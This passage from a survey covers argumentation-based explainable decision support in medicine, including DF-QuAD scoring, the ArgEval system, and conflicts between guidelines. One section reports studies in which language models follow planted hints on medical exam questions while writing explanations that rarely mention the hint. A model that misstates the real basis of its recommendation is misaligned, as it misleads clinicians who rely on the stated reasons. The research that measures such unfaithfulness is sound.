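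The clinician telephones the diabetes clinic and learns that someone filed another patient's letter in his record. This fact is argument d, which defeats c. The SGLT2 inhibitor is an option again, but the grounded extension contains only d, because removing an objection to a drug is not a reason to choose it over another. She learns that she still has a decision to make and that the letter should no longer affect it.

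The patient's goals can decide between the treatments. He would rather stay out of hospital than get the larger fall in glucose, so the software ranks a above b and treats b's attack on a as having failed, while a's attack on b still succeeds. The only extension is now {d, a}. The clinician can trace the recommendation to the patient's priorities, which she can ask him about, and to the mistaken letter, which she has already checked.

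The last row shows how this differs from a weighted score. If the letter is genuine, ranking a above b changes nothing, because it cancels only b's attack and c still defeats a. The developer has to build in this limit deliberately. If a strong enough preference could also cancel c's attack, a man who badly wanted to avoid hospital would get a recommendation for a drug that might be dangerous for him.

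### Schemes that generate the arguments

Dung's definitions do not help anyone find arguments. For that, researchers use argument schemes, which are templates for common patterns of reasoning. Each scheme comes with critical questions that show where someone could challenge it. Sassoon and colleagues wrote five schemes for treatment decisions with the help of a general practitioner. According to the central one, if a treatment promotes the patient's goal, given the facts about the patient, the clinician should consider it. It has four critical questions:

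1. Has the treatment already failed in this patient?
2. Has it caused this patient side effects?
3. Do any facts about the patient make it unsafe?
4. Are there other ways to reach the same goal?

If the answer to a critical question is "yes", the program builds a new argument from another scheme. The critical questions for an argument about a side effect, for example, are whether anything could relieve the side effect and whether something else could have caused it. The researchers started from a general scheme with 16 critical questions, but wrote specialised versions because earlier work had suggested that general schemes were too generic for clinicians to use.

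The template for a contraindication has two premises. The first is that giving the treatment to a patient with a certain characteristic will have a certain consequence, and the second is that this consequence is dangerous. Anyone who fills in the template has to name the harm, which MYCIN's rule on tetracycline left out.

However, the contraindication scheme has no critical questions, because the general scheme behind it has none. So the program could produce c for the invented patient, but no question would prompt anyone to look for d. A clinician could still add d by hand if she thought of it. A better remedy would be to restore one of the original 16 questions, "Are the believed circumstances true?"

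One of the paper's case studies concerns Rachel, a fictional 60-year-old with high blood pressure who has had a stroke. She starts a calcium-channel blocker and returns a few days later with a headache. The program now has one argument for a thiazide-like diuretic instead and another for stopping the first drug because of the headache. If her GP agrees that the drug caused the headache, the diuretic is the only option left. If he thinks something else caused it, his judgement becomes an argument that defeats the side-effect argument, and there are two preferred extensions, one for each drug.

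The second result is odd because the program presents the two drugs as equals. The NICE guideline that the researchers encoded tells clinicians to offer people over 55 a calcium-channel blocker, or a diuretic if that drug is unsuitable or if the patient has heart failure or a high risk of it. Once the GP has dismissed the headache, he has no reason to think the calcium-channel blocker unsuitable. The mutual attack shows that he will prescribe only one of the drugs, but it doesn't capture the guideline's order. As in the first row of the diabetes table, someone has to restore that order as a preference.

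### Arguing about preferences

A ranking such as "a above b" is hard to dispute because it is not an argument. In a metalevel framework, statements about arguments are arguments too. "The patient ranks avoiding admission first, so b does not defeat a" would be a node in the graph, and other arguments could attack it. If a nurse wrote last week that the patient most wanted to avoid another genital infection, her note could defeat the ranking. Both drugs would then be defensible again until someone asked him what he preferred. A disagreement between the patient's preferences and the clinician's can be represented in the same way.

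Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making*, built a system of this kind for people who have had a stroke. It combines body measurements, health records and guidelines with the preferences of the people the decisions affect. Feedback from a pilot study suggested that the system could run effectively over an extended period, but provided little evidence about whether it improved anyone's treatment.

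### Arguments from trial results

The arguments so far rest on guidelines, which take a long time to produce and cover broad groups of patients. Another line of work builds arguments directly from trials. Gorogiannis, Hunter and Williams, in *An Argument-based Approach to Reasoning with Clinical Knowledge*, write each result as a rule, with a group of patients on the left and a comparison of two treatments on the right. One trial involved women whose breast cancer had oestrogen receptors and had not reached the lymph nodes under the arm. Disease-free survival was 90% with chemotherapy and tamoxifen and 85% with tamoxifen alone. The rule is:

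node-negative ∧ receptor-positive ∧ breast cancer → chemotherapy with tamoxifen > tamoxifen alone

The ">" refers to one outcome, here disease-free survival. A rule about a broad group also applies to every narrower group inside it, so a patient can fall under two rules that favour opposite treatments. The researchers chose not to give the rule about the narrower group automatic priority, partly because clinicians sometimes go with the more general result. That seems right for trials, where a finding in a small subgroup is often less reliable than the overall one.

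Hunter and Williams extend the approach to several outcomes at once. In their teaching example, the contraceptive pill greatly reduces the risk of pregnancy (a risk ratio of 0.05 compared with no treatment) and very slightly reduces the risk of ovarian cancer (0.99). It slightly raises the risks of breast cancer (1.04) and of blood clots in deep veins (1.02). Any set of results that favour the same option supports an argument, so there are three arguments for the pill (from pregnancy, from ovarian cancer and from both together) and three against it.

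Meta-arguments and preferences over outcomes then decide between them. A meta-argument attacks another argument for relying on weak evidence. The result on ovarian cancer is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so a meta-argument defeats both arguments that use it. That leaves the argument from pregnancy against the three arguments from harms. Preferences between these take account of the size of the outcomes. If a woman cares more about a large reduction in the risk of pregnancy than about the two small increases in risk together, the argument from pregnancy wins.

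Meta-arguments are most useful when the treatment that appears best was tested in the weakest studies. In evidence that Hunter and Williams took from a NICE guideline on pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, heparin had a risk ratio of 0.26 and aspirin one of 0.83, so heparin looks far better on the numbers alone. But the heparin trials were neither randomised nor blind, and they covered very narrow groups of patients. Either weakness can serve as a meta-argument against the heparin result, and a clinician who prefers heparin can see which objection she would have to answer.

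The two and their colleagues also applied the method to more than 200 results on chemotherapy with radiotherapy for non-small-cell lung cancer, covering 27 regimens. They ran it under eight combinations of meta-arguments and preferences, and report that their analysis is finer-grained than the existing Cochrane review. If a treatment wins under all eight combinations, a clinician need not worry much about which combination is right. If it wins under only one, she should find out what that one assumes.

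### Guidelines that conflict

Guidelines usually cover one disease at a time, so a patient with three diseases may get conflicting recommendations. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) handles these conflicts with assumption-based argumentation. The developer supplies rules, a set of assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. An assumption, such as "follow this recommendation", is something the program may accept unless an attack defeats it. One set of assumptions attacks another if the rules lead from the first set to the contrary of an assumption in the second.

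For the invented patient, s could be the assumption "follow the recommendation to give an SGLT2 inhibitor", and k could be "follow the warning about SGLT2 inhibitors after ketoacidosis". Under one rule, k and a past episode on the record together imply the contrary of s, so k attacks s only if the record contains such an episode. The developer writes the rule once, and the program works out whether the attack applies to each patient.

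Čyras and Oliveira use an extended version called ABA+ for the patient's preferences over recommendations, and add the clinician's priorities over goals. This division is debatable, since the patient should surely decide whether avoiding an admission matters more than avoiding an infection. Unlike the diabetes table, ABA+ reverses an attack from a less preferred assumption instead of cancelling it, because cancelling a one-way attack would leave two conflicting recommendations standing together. But if the patient preferred the recommendation in s to the warning in k, ABA+ would reverse the attack and the drug would defeat the warning, so a careful developer would not let patients rank safety warnings against treatments.

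Software has to detect a conflict before it can resolve it, and *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) defines several types. An "intrinsic conflict" exists when two recommendations have equivalent conditions and conflicting actions. In an "implication conflict", one condition implies the other and the actions conflict, unless the more specific recommendation has priority. The recommendation for people with diabetes and heart failure, and the warning for those who have also had ketoacidosis, fit the second definition. Unlike in the trial results above, specificity should decide here, because a contraindication is meant to be an exception to a general recommendation.

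### From the graph to an explanation

If a system chooses treatments by evaluating a graph, the graph is a faithful explanation because it determined the recommendation. But it may contain far more than the clinician needs. Software can shorten the explanation of an accepted argument by selecting only the arguments that defend it and the attacking arguments they defeat. If the letter is in the record and has not been corrected, the shortened explanation is "gliclazide, because a past episode of ketoacidosis rules out the SGLT2 inhibitor".

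To explain why an argument is rejected, Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni looked for arguments or attacks whose removal would make it acceptable. Removing c would do this for the SGLT2 inhibitor, though the drug would then only be level with gliclazide. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it gives the clinician something to check.

The clinician wants to know why the system recommends one drug and not the other. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, note that earlier work on argumentation had dealt only with why a single argument was or was not acceptable. They define explanations of why one argument, the fact, is accepted and another, the foil, is not. While the letter stands, c explains both why gliclazide is accepted and why the SGLT2 inhibitor is not, since it defeats the foil and thereby defends the fact. That fits Lipton's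 requirement of a difference between the two. After the correction, and before anyone asks the man about his priorities, the clinician's question has no good answer, because each drug is acceptable in one preferred extension for the same reason. The system should display this tie.

In *An argumentation-based approach to generate domain-specific explanations*, Kökciyan, Parsons and colleagues (2021) turn argument graphs into sentences. They give each type of argument a text template with gaps for the patient's details. They also write templates for the attacks, because a list of accepted arguments doesn't explain why the others were rejected. Their invented patient, Baula, is a 32-year-old stroke survivor whose calcium-channel blocker has lowered her blood pressure but made her ankles swell. The graph has the same shape as the one for diabetes. The arguments for the current drug and for a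 diuretic attack each other, the argument from swelling attacks the argument for the current drug, and an argument from the drug's success in lowering her blood pressure attacks the argument from swelling.

There are two preferred extensions. For the one that favours the diuretic, the program prints that the GP should consider the drug because it promotes the goal of reducing blood pressure, and that the two drugs are alternatives and should not be given together. Both statements are true, but swapping the drugs' names would turn them into the explanation for the other extension. The program also prints that one scheme is a critical question of another, which describes the program's structure and would mean nothing to a GP.

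A more serious fault in the same example is that the argument from the first drug's success, which concludes that the GP should offer that drug, belongs to both extensions. A GP who reads the explanation for switching to the diuretic will therefore also read that the current drug remains an option. The program did not detect this contradiction because it checks an extension only for conflicts that someone has recorded, and nobody had listed an attack between those two arguments.

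### Explaining through dialogue

Clinicians rarely want the whole graph at once, and a dialogue lets them ask for the part they need. *EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that gives one dense explanation and then takes questions. The chatbot is meant for patients managing their own conditions, but a clinician's tool could work the same way. Its first message gives the patient's state, the source of the advice, the treatment, its expected result and the goal. In the sample conversation, Frida, who is pregnant, has a fever and a headache from COVID-19, and the chatbot recommends paracetamol. She asks why it relies on NICE, why that field of medicine is relevant, and whether she could take something else.

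The argumentation engine computes all the answers beforehand. The chatbot compares the words of the question with its stored explanations and returns the closest match. This stops it from inventing a reason, but it may return the wrong one, and it replies at random when it cannot match the question. It may also be unable to handle questions about earlier parts of the conversation. When several opening explanations are acceptable, the chatbot picks one at random. In the diabetes case after the correction, it could present either drug with a confident justification and no sign that the other was equally defensible, whereas a tool for clinicians should display both.

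In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) designed rules for a discussion among experts, who could be people or programs. They based the rules on 14 requirements drawn from medical papers about communication, many of them about cancer case conferences. The rules distinguish three requests that people often confuse. A participant asks for an explanation if she accepts a claim but does not understand why it is true, for a justification if she does not accept it, and for a clarification if she does not understand a term. A clinician who agrees with the SGLT2 inhibitor and one who doubts it may both type "why?", but the second needs to know what defeats the argument for gliclazide.

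A participant who disagrees must ask for a justification or put forward an alternative, and anyone who cannot justify a claim must retract it. When the discussion ends, the software counts every unchallenged statement as agreed. This speeds up the discussion, but a junior doctor who stays silent out of deference is recorded as agreeing with the consultant.

The researchers tried the game with final-year medical students, who discussed the diagnosis of a patient with a thyroid disorder in groups of three. The students found it useful for sharing knowledge, and one thought that asking for clarification felt less personal because the program required it. Three of the six students whose views the paper counts thought that a request to "justify" sounded aggressive. No conflicts arose in the discussions, so the study didn't test how well the game resolves disagreement, which matters most in a dispute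 over treatment.

### Strength and probability

In Dung's framework, an attack either succeeds or fails, although medical reasons vary in strength. Suppose a developer adds NICE's limited evidence on people with both diabetes and heart failure to the diabetes graph as a meta-argument, e, which attacks a. Nothing attacks e, so it defeats a, and the only extension becomes {d, e, b}, even if a is ranked above b. A modest doubt about the evidence therefore defeats a just as a history of ketoacidosis would, and the graph favours gliclazide although nobody has shown that its evidence is any better.

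One repair is to add more arguments, such as one that attacks e on the grounds that the evidence is strong for people at high cardiovascular risk, like this man. Another is to give arguments numerical strengths. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) uses graphs whose arrows represent support as well as attack and run from symptoms through diagnoses to treatments. The treatment with the greatest strength is chosen. In the paper's example, a PCR test result strengthens the case for antiviral therapy and weakens the case for the alternative, so it works as a contrastive explanation. However, as in a weighted score, enough support for a drug might outweigh a contraindication unless the developer prevents it.

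Probabilities suit some arguments better than others. The clinician may be unsure whether the letter belongs to another patient, and put the chance at 80%. Software can then evaluate the graph with and without d. If the man's priorities favour the SGLT2 inhibitor, that drug is acceptable with probability 0.8 and gliclazide with probability 0.2. This is not a recommendation for the SGLT2 inhibitor, because a 20% chance that he has had ketoacidosis may be far too high, depending on how dangerous another episode would be and how much the drug would help him. Judging that requires estimates of benefit and harm, which the graph doesn't contain. In practice, she should make another telephone call about the letter.

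### How large a graph can a clinician use?

The diabetes graph has four arguments and takes a minute to understand, but graphs built from evidence grow quickly. In the pill example, two results on each side gave three arguments per side. In general, n results give 2ⁿ − 1 arguments, so ten results on each side would give 1,023 per side, too many to read during an appointment.

Hunter and Williams display only the outcome, in a small diagram with a box for each treatment and arrows showing which is superior. Kökciyan and colleagues' program starts from the argumentation schemes relevant to the decision and builds only the arguments that follow from them. For a single patient, a screen could show only the arguments that defend the recommended drug and defeat the clinician's own plan.

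A short graph has a drawback too. If it contains no contraindication, the clinician can't tell whether the program searched for one and found nothing, or never searched. Critical questions could help because they amount to a checklist, and the screen could show which questions the program had applied and which records it had searched for the answers.

### Who writes the arguments, and who updates them?

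All of these systems depend on people to supply the knowledge. Sassoon and colleagues found it time-consuming to draw out one GP's reasoning, but they argue that other developers can reuse the schemes and that guidelines are already highly structured. Both points are fair, though people can still make mistakes when they turn a guideline into rules. The published rules allow one group of drugs for patients under 55 and another for patients over 55, so a patient who is exactly 55 gets neither. The guideline's wording has the same gap, but a doctor would fill it without noticing.

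The GP who helped write the schemes also checked the results on the case studies. This is a reasonable first test, but it can only show that the program reproduces his reasoning. The researchers planned to compare the program's recommendations with those of ten GPs. Disagreement among the ten would be informative, because a graph written by one expert may have a single preferred extension where a graph written by a group would have two.

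Guidelines also change. The paper encodes NICE's hypertension guideline CG127, which NICE had replaced in 2019 with NG136, the version linked in the paper's own footnote. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in a clinic it could produce a carefully justified recommendation based on withdrawn advice. Keeping arguments separate makes updating easier, because a developer can replace one rule and rerun the calculation. The developer must also check the attacks, because a new drug needs an arrow to and from each of its alternatives, and a missing arrow can produce a contradiction like the one in Baula's case.

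Language models could take over some of this work. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) applies them to four brain tumour guidelines, one of them more than 200 pages long, but the researchers still selected the relevant pages by hand.

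## Can language models supply arguments that explain their own recommendations?

A language model can write arguments for a graph, or explain a recommendation without one. Given the invented patient's notes, a current model will write several steps about heart failure, glucose and hypoglycaemia, then name a drug. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and developers use them because writing them out often makes a model's answers more accurate. The steps are often a poor record of how the model reached its answer, though readers tend to treat them as a reliable one.

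### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say that a chain of thought is faithful only if the answer depends on the written steps, each step makes a difference, and the steps include every important cause. They also require sound reasoning, although a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. In one of their examples, researchers examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it worked out 36 + 59 partly from a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

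The clearest evidence comes from experiments with hints. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added an answer to the question as a hint and looked at cases where models used it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, but Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

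This is a problem for any system that asks for the clinician's plan to use as the foil. If she types "planning gliclazide", a language model might recommend gliclazide because she typed it, but cite glucose control as the reason. The experiment did not test the effect of a plan in the notes, which is a weaker cue than a line giving the correct option. Still, a careful developer would have the model produce its recommendation before it receives her plan.

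Other researchers remove information to see whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, or 31.1% when the concept was a treatment. Afolabi and colleagues found that about 10% of reasoning steps changed the answer when removed.

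These percentages probably make the models look less faithful than they are. If two facts in a question each point to the same answer, deleting either one will leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. In Bolla's study, deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts, but the difference could also arise because easy questions tend to contain several clues to the right answer.

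In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions in which they had changed facts instead of deleting them. They reversed a severity, negated a finding, or altered the patient's age or sex. On average, in 72.9% of cases the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and a small Llama model still wrote about the acute form. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5%, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. But the reasoning is worrying, because a clinician who read it would think the model had considered her patient when it had described a more typical one.

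Most models in these studies are small or have been superseded, so the rates may be different for current ones. The tests also used multiple-choice questions rather than real treatment decisions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. Graders can check whether a written reason is true, but finding out whether it affected the answer requires changing the input and running the model again. Many developers skip this test. Of 35 medical papers in a sample that Barez and colleagues classified, 14 relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked.

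### Why clinicians might defer to it

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, propose an explanation of how written reasoning could affect clinicians. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system appear to think, and that readers defer to it when they also believe it knows more than they do. Appearing to think is not enough, since people often disregard what other people think. A clinician who believes the system knows more may use its reasons in place of her own assessment instead of weighing them alongside it. The paper cites an earlier study in which explanations contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

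Lack and colleagues want user training on AI to warn against asking models for reasons. This seems too strong for treatment decisions, because a clinician can check a medical reason against the guideline even if it did not influence the model. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* also provides some evidence that showing a model's reasoning does not always make users more likely to follow wrong advice. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those given standard output. But Lack and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong recommendation may not lead the clinician to reject it, and this is harder to answer.

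An experiment with citations suggests that apparent support can lead physicians to accept wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, including some about treatment. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The physicians judged the support themselves, so the cases where they saw support may have been harder. The study also tested citations rather than chains of thought. Even so, the results are a reason for caution, because language models are very good at writing wrong answers that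 seem well supported.

### Letting a formula decide

A developer can have a language model write only the arguments for and against each treatment, rather than asking it for a recommendation and then for its reasons. The model also rates the strength of each argument with a number. A fixed formula then computes a score for each treatment from the arguments and their strengths, so the recommendation depends on the arguments by design.

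The usual structure is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, which adds support relations and base scores to the arguments and attacks in Dung's framework. A is a set of arguments, R⁻ records which arguments attack which, and R⁺ records which support which. The function τ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the other arguments are considered. One argument is the claim that the treatment is suitable, and its final strength is the treatment's score.

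Several formulas can compute that final strength. A common one is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the attackers into one joint strength, and does the same for the supporters:

joint strength of v₁, …, vₙ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If there are no arguments on one side, its joint strength is 0. With base score b, joint support s and joint attack a, the final strength is:

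- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if support is at least as strong as attack
- b − b(a − s) if attack is stronger.

The formula takes the gap in strength between supporters and attackers and moves the score that fraction of the way towards 1 if the supporters are stronger, or towards 0 if the attackers are. If other arguments support or attack these, the software computes the strengths of the lowest arguments first and works upwards.

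### From guidelines to a score

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* describes ArgEval, which Adam Dejl, Matthew Williams and Francesca Toni built on this structure and tested on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It works in five steps:

1. **Guidelines.** Software splits the relevant pages of four guidelines into 67 short passages.
2. **Options.** A language model lists the treatments it finds in the passages. It found 179, and the researchers kept nine single treatments that appeared in at least three of the guidelines.
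3. **Arguments.** For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against, describes the patients each argument applies to, and assigns its strength. It then turns each description into a condition that software can check, such as "age 65 or over".
4. **Case data.** The model reads a description of one patient and fills in the facts that the conditions mention.
5. **Score.** Software deletes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any arguments attached to it, and applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

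ArgEval runs the first three steps once and reuses the results for every later patient. Some versions also give the model an argument scheme that an expert helped write. The scheme's critical questions cover contraindications, whether the guidelines establish a net benefit, and whether an alternative would be better.

The paper's example is an 85-year-old man with a glioblastoma in the thalamus, deep in the brain. His Karnofsky score, which measures how well a patient copes with daily life, is 90 out of 100. ArgEval has four arguments about surgically removing the tumour.

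| Argument | Strength | Condition | Does he meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: patients live longer after complete removal than after partial removal or a biopsy | 0.8 | Grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible, Karnofsky score of 70 or more | No |
| For: surgery is the standard first treatment and provides tissue for diagnosis | 0.8 | Grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible | No |
| Against: if the tumour's location makes removal unsafe, do a biopsy instead | 0.88 | Tumour involves a critical brain structure, or Karnofsky score of 49 or less | Yes |
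| Against: in elderly patients, randomised trials have not shown longer survival after removal than after biopsy | 0.7 | Grade 4 tumour, age 65 or over | Yes |

The record lists safe removal as impossible, so neither supporting argument applies. The two attacking arguments have a joint strength of 1 − (0.12 × 0.3) = 0.964. The treatment's score starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.964) = 0.018, so ArgEval does not recommend surgery.

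The clinician can work out exactly what each argument contributed. The score would be 0.15 without the argument about location and 0.06 without the one about age. Surgery would be a poor option either way, so the deletion test that Bolla and colleagues used would count neither argument as a cause of the recommendation, although the two together produced all of it.

### What the clinician cannot tell from the score

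Suppose the record listed the tumour as safely removable and everything else stayed the same. The two supporting arguments would count again, with a joint strength of 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96. The opposing arguments would be stronger by only 0.004, so the score would be 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.004) = 0.498. A treatment with no arguments would score 0.5. From the score alone, the clinician could not tell whether strong arguments were almost evenly balanced, which may be equipoise, or the system had no information to offer. Showing the joint strengths for and against next to the score would distinguish the two cases.

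The score of 0.498 also reflects a mistake. The argument about location concerns tumours that surgeons cannot remove safely, but its formal condition checks only whether the tumour involves a critical structure. The argument still counts against surgery in this altered case, even though removal is recorded as safe. If the condition also checked whether removal was unsafe, only the argument about age would count against surgery, and the score would be 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.26) = 0.63. A clinician might notice the mistake by reading the arguments but could not detect it from the score alone.

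DF-QuAD also treats every argument as a separate reason. Surgery may be the standard first treatment partly because of the survival results, in which case the two supporting arguments overlap. Merging them into one argument with a strength of 0.8 would lower the score from 0.498 to 0.418. A language model can easily write the same reason twice in different words, and each version would count toward the score.

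The scores also depend on the formula. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) applies four published formulas to one small graph and gets 0.62, 0.41, 0.37 and 0.19, the last from DF-QuAD. Another of the four, quadratic energy, adds up the strengths on each side instead of multiplying. It would give surgery 0.143 instead of 0.018 for the 85-year-old, and 0.5002 instead of 0.498 in the altered case. A system that recommended everything above 0.5 would therefore recommend surgery in the altered case under quadratic energy but not under DF-QuAD, and no clinical evidence favours either formula.

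As in the weighted score, enough benefits can outweigh a contraindication. Suppose two arguments with a strength of 0.8 support the SGLT2 inhibitor for the man with diabetes, and his past ketoacidosis attacks it with a strength of 0.9. The drug scores 0.53, so the benefits narrowly outweigh the contraindication. Raising the attack to 1, the highest possible value, lowers the score only to 0.48. To make the contraindication decisive, the developer would have to add a separate rule or have the contraindication attack each supporting argument too. At full strength, those attacks would reduce the supporting arguments to zero.

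*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses the same kind of framework outside medicine, describes such strengths as comparison scores rather than calibrated probabilities. The value 0.018 is therefore not the probability that surgery will help this man.

### The test on constructed patients

Dejl, Williams and Toni tested ArgEval on 360 constructed patients, one for every combination of four ages, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations, three tumour-marker results and two sexes. A language model wrote a short description of each patient. With nine treatments per patient, this gave 3,240 decisions. The researchers labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that an oncologist had advised on and reviewed.

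The researchers ran eight versions of ArgEval with each of two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. For comparison, they gave the same models the guideline passages and the patient's description and asked directly for a score. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, and the better of the two models asked directly matched 87.8%, a difference of about 14 decisions out of 3,240. The comparison also favours ArgEval because it sets the best of 16 versions against the better of two.

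The versions varied widely, and the worst matched only 44.3%. In half of them, the language model assigned each treatment its own starting score instead of 0.5, and none of these matched more than 77%. The researchers' explanation is that a treatment with a high starting score may still be wrong for a particular patient. The variation is a practical problem because a hospital that built such a system for another disease would need a good set of labelled cases to find out whether its version was good.

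The way the researchers counted matches may also have helped the versions that start at 0.5. They matched "recommended" to scores from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" to 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" to 0 to 0.5. The ranges overlap deliberately to reflect uncertainty in medicine, but 0.5 fits all three labels, so a program that gave every treatment that score would apparently be right every time. The researchers' other measure, which checks the order of the treatments and gives 1 for a perfect ranking, is more informative here. The best-matching version of ArgEval scored 0.977 on it and the better plain model 0.958, so ArgEval seems to rank treatments at least as well as a plain model of the same size. It also generated less than half as much text, because it needs the language model only to read each new case.

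Accuracy can fall when a model writes arguments and a formula then uses them to decide. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested an earlier method of this kind on debates and discussions, none of them medical. That method was right about 65% of the time, while the same model answering directly was right 74% of the time. The paper's own method, which builds the arguments around what each speaker said, reached 78%, so the quality of the arguments seems to matter more than whether they are used.

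No clinicians have used ArgEval to treat patients, and the researchers leave user studies to future work. The constructed patients were much simpler than real ones, with five characteristics each and no scanned letters.

### Correcting an argument for every later patient

When a clinician corrects a language model used on its own, she usually changes the answer for only one patient. In ArgEval, she can correct the shared arguments, and the change applies to every patient who meets the conditions of those arguments. The ArgEval paper calls this global contestability.

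The researchers demonstrated this with the 85-year-old. ArgEval had at first scored surgery and a 60 Gy course of radiotherapy at 0.51 each, above the chemotherapy drug temozolomide. According to the labels, only temozolomide was suitable for him. The language model had not inferred from the word "thalamus" that surgeons could not safely remove the tumour. The researchers therefore amended the definition of "safe removal" to exclude tumours in deep structures such as the thalamus, which lowered the score for surgery to 0.02. They also changed the strengths of six arguments about the radiotherapy. Across all 360 patients, agreement with the labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

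A rise of this size from one case is impressive, but the test conditions favoured it. A third of the constructed patients had tumours in the thalamus, so improving one definition affected 120 of them. The researchers also knew the correct labels when they made the changes, and they measured the improvement on the same set the case came from.

The change to the definition is a good correction because it adds a medical fact that anyone can check. The changes to the radiotherapy arguments are harder to defend, because the researchers chose the new strengths to correct the ranking rather than to reflect new evidence about radiotherapy. They lowered four supporters from around 0.9 to 0.75 and raised two attackers, one from 0.85 to 0.97 and the other from 0.8 to 0.9. The joint strengths of the supporters and the attackers were both already close to 1, so under the DF-QuAD formula these fairly large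 changes lowered the score only from 0.515 to 0.4995, just enough to take it below 0.5. A clinician who later read "0.75" next to one of these arguments couldn't tell that the number had been chosen to correct the ranking.

Sharing corrections also spreads any mistakes in them. A hospital would need someone to review each change and rerun earlier cases before the change took effect. It would also have to limit some corrections to one patient. If the diabetic man's file contains another patient's letter, the correction belongs only in his record. His wish to avoid another infection also applies only to him. But if the system has no argument about ketoacidosis, someone should add one for every patient.

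### What the explanation is faithful to

ArgEval's graph faithfully explains its score because the formula calculates the score from the graph alone. This guarantee covers only the last step. Before that, a language model writes the arguments, chooses their strengths, turns their conditions into code and reads the patient's notes. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a wrong score that the graph still explains faithfully. This happened with surgery's first score of 0.51, which the formula calculated correctly from a wrong fact about the tumour.

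Clinicians can check an argument against the guideline, although they may have to search for the right passage because ArgEval's design links passages to treatments rather than to individual arguments. They can also check the case data against the notes. The strengths are the hardest part to check. In ArgEval, a language model gave the argument about location 0.88 and the one about age 0.7, and nothing in the framework determines those numbers. If a clinician asked the model to justify them, she would get another written explanation with all the problems described above.

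This is still better than an unaided chain of thought, because experts can inspect the arguments and strengths before the system advises on any patient. But the language model now supplies the inputs from which a formula computes a recommendation, instead of making a recommendation and then explaining it. The arguments explain the result only because the formula computes it from them. If a developer passes the finished graph back to a language model for the final decision, the arguments are no longer guaranteed to explain that decision. One of the methods that Han and colleagues tested works this way. It marks which pieces of evidence survive the attacks on them, then gives a language model the evidence and the marks and asks for an answer. The two designs could look identical on a clinician's screen, so the developer should disclose which one she is using.

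Villarroya-Martínez's doctoral project (2026), *Application of Artificial Intelligence for the Retrieval, Processing and Generation of Knowledge*, proposes dividing the work among several cooperating programs, or agents, driven by language models. One retrieves evidence from patient records and the literature and stores it in a structured form. Another turns the evidence into arguments and counterarguments, and a third determines which are acceptable. A coordinating agent manages the process.

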